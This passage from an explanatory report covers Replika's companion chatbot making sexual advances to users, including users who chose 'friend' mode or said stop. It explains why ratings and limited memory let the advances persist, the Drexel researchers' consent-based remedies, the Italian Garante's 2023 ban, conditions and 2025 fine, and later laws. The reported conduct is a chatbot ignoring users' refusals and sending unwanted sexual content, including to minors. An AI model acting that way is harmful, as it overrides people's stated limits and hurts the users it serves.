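Users who downvoted an advance often thought they were teaching their own chatbot. But Luka told the Garante that it removed the link between a rating and the user who gave it before the rating reached the model. Under this process, a downvote might later change the model slightly for everyone, but it could not immediately stop that user's chatbot from making advances.

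A chatbot should stop as soon as a user types "stop," but a language model processes the word as ordinary text and, in a roleplay, may treat it as dialogue. Namvarpour and colleagues propose a "foolproof" safeword that would end the interaction immediately, or a traffic-light signal for how comfortable the user is. For the safeword to be foolproof, the app itself would have to detect it rather than rely on the model. Users would also have to know about it, and Kent had never heard of the stop command that Replika already had.

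The relationship setting seems to have influenced replies without forbidding any. Replika explained in its blog post that it classified every message as "safe", "unsafe", "romantic", "insult" or "self-harm", then generated a reply based on that class and the user's relationship with the chatbot, among other things. The Drexel researchers want users to set "soft" and "hard" limits at the outset instead. Luka had most of what it needed to enforce a hard limit. The system Fedorenko described generated 10 candidate replies for each request, so the app could have discarded the romantic ones for anyone who had ruled them out and sent one of the others. The classifier would have made some mistakes, and it may not have existed when most of the complaints were written. The post mentions ChatGPT, so it dates from the end of November 2022 at the earliest.

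Even if the chatbot obeyed a refusal at first, it might not have done so for long. Fedorenko's team limited the model's input and output to 100 tokens, or roughly 75 English words. After a few messages, the input would no longer include the refusal, and the model would write as if it had never happened. The limit may have changed by 2022, but in February 2023 Kuyda still described better memory as a future improvement. The app stored some profile details and interests separately, but one reviewer who had asked only for friendship and had mentioned a boyfriend still received sexual messages on the second day. The Drexel researchers recommend giving chatbots a lasting memory of each user's limits, and they point to Memory Sandbox, a tool that lets people see and change what a chatbot remembers.

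They also recommend that the chatbot regularly check whether the user is comfortable and offer emotional support after intense conversations. These proposals all draw on affirmative consent, a feminist idea that consent should be voluntary, informed, specific, open to withdrawal and "unburdensome". Some of the proposals don't meet the last condition well. A safeword helps only after an advance has begun, and someone who chose "friend" should not need one. Asking whether the user is comfortable with sexual talk may itself be unwelcome. Limits set in advance burden users less, especially if the default is no sexual content, which is close to what Kent and S wanted.

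To address skewed ratings, the paper suggests Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that trains a model to follow written principles and relies less on human ratings. It is mainly a training method, although the paper describes it as a way to monitor replies in real time. An app would therefore need something else to catch any advances the model still made.

Namvarpour and colleagues did not test any of these remedies, but Luka tested a different one. It fine-tuned its model on several hundred sample answers about difficult subjects, including sexism and sexual abuse, and compared versions of the chatbot to see whether users marked fewer replies as offensive. The company reported that the training worked "reasonably well in short contexts", which is little help to someone whose chatbot makes another advance days after they refused the first.

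## What did the regulator and the company change, and did it work?

### The urgent order

On 2 February 2023, a few weeks after the Vice investigation, the Garante ordered Luka to stop processing the personal data of users in Italy. A chatbot cannot answer people without processing what they write, so the order amounted to a ban. Luka blocked the app and the website there.

The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* (2023), begins with press reports of tests that had shown risks to minors and emotionally vulnerable people. The Garante found that users had to give only a name, an email address and a gender to register. Nothing blocked users who said outright that they were minors, and the chatbot gave them replies that the Garante considered clearly unsuitable. The Garante also noted that several app store reviewers had complained of sexually inappropriate content.

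The stated age limits for Replika were inconsistent. The app stores rated it for people over 17. The terms of service banned children under 13 and required a parent's permission for anyone under 18, while the privacy policy mentioned only children under 13. Luka could not use a contract to justify using minors' data, because minors in Italy cannot enter into a contract for a service like this. Because Luka could not tell which users were minors, the Garante applied the order to all users in Italy.

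This was a data protection case centred on minors. The Garante enforces the GDPR, the EU law on what companies may do with personal data, and it made no ruling on whether Replika had harassed adults. In its order, it did express concern for vulnerable people of any age, reasoning that an app meant to influence users' moods could increase the risks to them. But an Italian adult who had chosen "friend" and received advances anyway was protected only because they could no longer use Replika at all.

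### Six conditions for reopening

On 22 June 2023, the Garante suspended the order on condition that Luka do six things:

- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- put an age gate, which asks for a date of birth and refuses anyone under the minimum age, on every registration page;
- add a "cooling-off period" to stop minors who had been refused from entering a different date of birth;
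- give users an easy way to exercise their data rights, such as having their data erased;
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly with software that looked for signs of age in what users wrote;
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate content, so that the chatbot would not repeat it.

Only the last condition deals directly with unwanted advances. It could help adults as well as minors, but only after the first advance.

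A week earlier, Luka had also promised that users in Italy would not be able to have sexual conversations once the app reopened. They would get a free version and a paid version with romantic but no sexual content. Luka argued that asking for payment card details would serve as an additional age check. This is better than asking for a date of birth, though a teenager may have a card or borrow a parent's.

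In July, Luka told the Garante that it had met all six conditions. The Garante later compared several of Luka's statements with its own findings, including technical checks of the app as it stood in April 2025.

| What Luka said | What the Garante found |
|---|---|
| The mobile app had an age gate even before the February 2023 order | Registration had asked only for name, email address and gender |
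| A 24-hour cooling-off period stops minors from trying again with a different date of birth | It failed in a browser's incognito mode, where a user could register with another email address, even a fictitious one |
| Users who identify themselves as under 18 must confirm their age again | This happened only if they said so unambiguously |
| Users can report content to stop the chatbot from repeating it | Users could flag conversations, but the Garante could not determine what effect this had |

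Users could also change their date of birth in their profile after registering, and Luka did nothing to verify it. A child who had lied to get past the age gate could therefore enter their real age later and keep using the app.

The finding about flagged conversations matters most for adults, who need to know whether flagging an advance will stop their chatbot from making more. Two years after the order, the regulator could not tell whether flagging had this effect.

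### The paywall claim

In May 2023, Luka told the Garante that it had placed all adult content behind a paywall, "out of reach of minors". That claim is hard to reconcile with the advances that Cole and the Our Safer Schools testers received in friend mode, or with the blurred pictures that Replika sent to free users.

The claim may be true in a narrow sense, if "adult content" meant full erotic roleplay and unblurred pictures. Luka may also have been describing the app as it was in May, after it had restricted sexual content. But the paywall did little to stop the chatbot from making sexual propositions on the free tier, and a 14-year-old who receives one has already received sexual content, even if continuing the scene costs money.

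### The fine and the appeal

The Garante notified Luka of three alleged infringements in February 2024. The company neither replied nor asked for a hearing. In its decision of 10 April 2025, the authority upheld most of the charges, judging the app as it had been on 2 February 2023:

- Luka had not identified a legal basis for each way it used personal data, including the development of its language model.
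- Its privacy policy was available only in English, did not explain how long Luka kept data, and could mislead users about transfers to the United States.
- It had no system for checking users' ages, and so had collected data from minors that a service for adults did not need.

The Garante announced a €5 million fine in a press release, *AI* (2025), but the published decision omits the amount. A notice from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), *AI*, gives one total for all three groups of breaches, so it is unclear how much was for failing to keep minors out. The Garante also gave Luka 30 days to fix its age checks and the remaining faults in its privacy policy.

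The Garante dropped the charges concerning children's consent. It reasoned that Luka did not offer Replika to minors, so it did not need a legal basis for processing data it was not supposed to have. This was rather generous, because the terms of service that the Garante had cited in its urgent order allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to use the app with a parent's permission. The 2025 decision treats the privacy policy's reference to under-13s as a mistake and does not explain how the terms fit with an adults-only service.

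Luka's appeal against the decision is still pending, according to a note on the Garante's website. The Garante has since lost a similar case. In March 2026, a court in Rome annulled its €15 million fine against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, and the Garante removed the decision imposing the fine, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), from its website. The court did not consider whether OpenAI had broken the law, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15m fine and it wasn't even close* (2026). Under the GDPR, a company with its main European base in one country answers mainly to that country's regulator. The court held that the Garante had lost its authority over the case because Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as that base in February 2024, nine months before the Garante issued the fine.

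Luka made a similar argument in May 2023, when it told the Garante that its only European establishment was in the Netherlands, where some of its staff helped to decide how it used data. The Garante rejected this because Luka had not named the Dutch company, given its address or supplied any documents, and because Luka's own terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. If Luka can prove that it had a real Dutch base before April 2025, the OpenAI ruling should help it considerably. Otherwise its case is much weaker than OpenAI's was. Winning on this point would not settle whether the findings about age checks were correct.

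When it announced the fine, the Garante opened a separate inquiry into how Luka developed and trained its model. It asked what kinds of personal data the company had used, how it had assessed the risks, and whether it had anonymized the data. This inquiry is more relevant to the adults' complaints, since ratings from some users may have taught the chatbot to flirt with others. But it mainly concerns whether Luka could lawfully use the data, and a lawfully trained chatbot can still make unwanted advances. The press summary of the Garante's annual report, *Relazione sull'attività 2025* (2026), mentions "relational" AI among the areas in which the authority acted that year, but does not name Replika or give any result of the inquiry.

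### Erotic roleplay is removed and partly restored

In early February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay for users everywhere. Kuyda said the aim was to keep Replika to "PG-13 romance" and denied that the Italian order had prompted the change.

The order gives Kuyda some support. It covered only users in Italy and did not require Luka to remove sexual content, so blocking the app there was enough to comply. But when Luka asked the Garante on 31 March to lift the order, it listed the restriction on sexual content among its responses to it. That does not prove Kuyda wrong, because a company trying to reopen its service has good reason to mention anything that might please the regulator. Vice's investigation had also given Luka a reason to act before the order arrived. The order may have hastened a change that the company already wanted to make.

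Many users were distraught. Companions that had taken part in sexual scenes for months or years now deflected them, and people described this as rejection or bereavement. Moderators of Replika's Reddit forum posted links to suicide-prevention resources. These accounts came from people upset enough to write about the change, so they do not show how most subscribers felt. Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier research in which changes to a chatbot's behaviour also distressed users who had become attached to it.

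Some of the anger was about money, since people had bought a year's subscription partly for erotic roleplay and Luka withdrew it without warning. But the removal also took away something that had helped some of them. S, one of Cole's interviewees, had received sexual threats but later valued a roleplay she had chosen to start. A blanket removal would have prevented both. An opt-in, if the app enforced it, would have protected her from the threats and still let her ask for the roleplay. She would also have needed a way to stop a scene once it had begun.

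On 24 March 2023, Kuyda announced that users who had joined before 1 February could go back to the 30 January version of Replika. She acknowledged that the change had hurt them. A week later, Luka described the same arrangement to the Garante as a restriction, saying that it had limited sexual conversations to people who were already active on 1 February.

This gave legacy users a kind of opt-in, because they could choose whether to restore the old version. But that was the version users had complained about, so anyone who restored it for erotic roleplay presumably also got back a chatbot that might not stop when told to. New users had no such choice, even if they clearly asked for sexual content.

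The cut-off date was also a poor safeguard for minors. By the Garante's account, Replika did not check anyone's age before 2 February 2023, so Luka was reserving sexual content for users who had joined without being asked their age. The new age gate was on the registration pages, which existing users had already passed. The software meant to detect minors in conversation worked only when they stated their age plainly. Restoring the old version to paying users would have excluded some minors, but only those who could not get a payment card.

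Luka's policy has become clearer about age, and its February 2024 privacy policy states that the service is only for adults. The company may not have kept to its aim of mild romance, since it was still advertising roleplay in the summer of 2024.

### Did the advances become less common?

Complaints in the Drexel data fell after Luka restricted sexual content in February 2023. The Italian ban cannot have caused the drop directly, because the reviews came from the US store. If the Garante contributed, it was by influencing the changes Luka made for all users.

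The restriction probably reduced unwanted advances, because it stopped the chatbot from sending sexual pictures, which had been among the most common complaints. But the share of reviews with complaints about harassment could also have fallen for other reasons. Users who disliked the advances may already have left. Users angry about the restriction may have posted many negative reviews, which would make harassment complaints a smaller share even if their number stayed the same.

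The months after 24 March, when legacy users could have erotic roleplay again, are more informative than the first few weeks. Complaints about harassment had still not returned to their peak when the data ended in October 2023. This suggests that Luka could offer sexual content to people who asked for it without provoking as many complaints as before. The evidence is not conclusive, because the reviews do not show how many people restored the old version, and those who did were the least likely to object to its sexual content.

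The two teams that tested companion apps in late 2025 recorded no explicit sexual messages from Replika. This is encouraging for new users, but neither test followed a long relationship in which a user repeatedly refused sexual advances. The best later evidence on minors comes from the Garante's technical checks, which found that the age gate was still easy to get around in April 2025.

### Newer rules and who they protect

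California's SB 243, a law on companion chatbots that took effect on 1 January 2026, deals with sexual content only for minors. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or directly telling the minor to engage in sexually explicit conduct. A suggestive written message could fall outside both restrictions. The duty also applies only when the operator knows the user is a minor, whereas the Garante faulted Luka for not trying to find out whether users were minors.

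SB 243 gives adults other protections. An operator must tell users they are talking to an AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for damages. But the rule about sexual content does not protect an adult whose chatbot keeps flirting after a refusal.

Officials elsewhere in the United States have also focused on children. In August 2025, 44 attorneys general warned chatbot and social media companies, including Luka, in a letter that they would "answer for it" if they knowingly harmed children, according to *Attorneys General To AI Chatbot Companies*, a news report reposted by Poliverso. The letter created no new legal duty, but the attorneys general can enforce their states' existing consumer protection laws.

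The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, opened an inquiry into companion chatbots the following month. It ordered seven companies, including Character.AI's developer and Meta, to explain how they test for and limit harm to children and teenagers, and how they make money from users' engagement. Luka was not one of the seven. The FTC used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing any company of breaking the law.

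In January 2025, the advocacy groups Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed an FTC complaint about Replika. They accused Luka of deceptive marketing and of designing the chatbot to make users emotionally dependent. The complaint is not limited to minors, and consumer law could be a promising route for adults. If a company sells a chatbot as a supportive friend and it then makes sexual advances, a user could argue that the company misled them, without having to show that a chatbot can intend to harass anyone. But the FTC does not have to act on a complaint, and the groups' claims are allegations rather than findings.

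In Europe, the legal position of adults has changed since Namvarpour and colleagues wrote their paper. Their argument for holding developers liable relied partly on the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for people harmed by AI to obtain evidence and prove that a company's fault caused the harm. The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, and did so later that year.

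A separate EU law, the revised Product Liability Directive, remains. It treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets adults as well as minors claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. Psychological harm counts only if it is medically recognised, so being disgusted or upset by a chatbot's sexual threats would not be enough. Someone who developed an anxiety disorder after such threats might have a claim, but would still have to prove that the product was defective and had caused the disorder.
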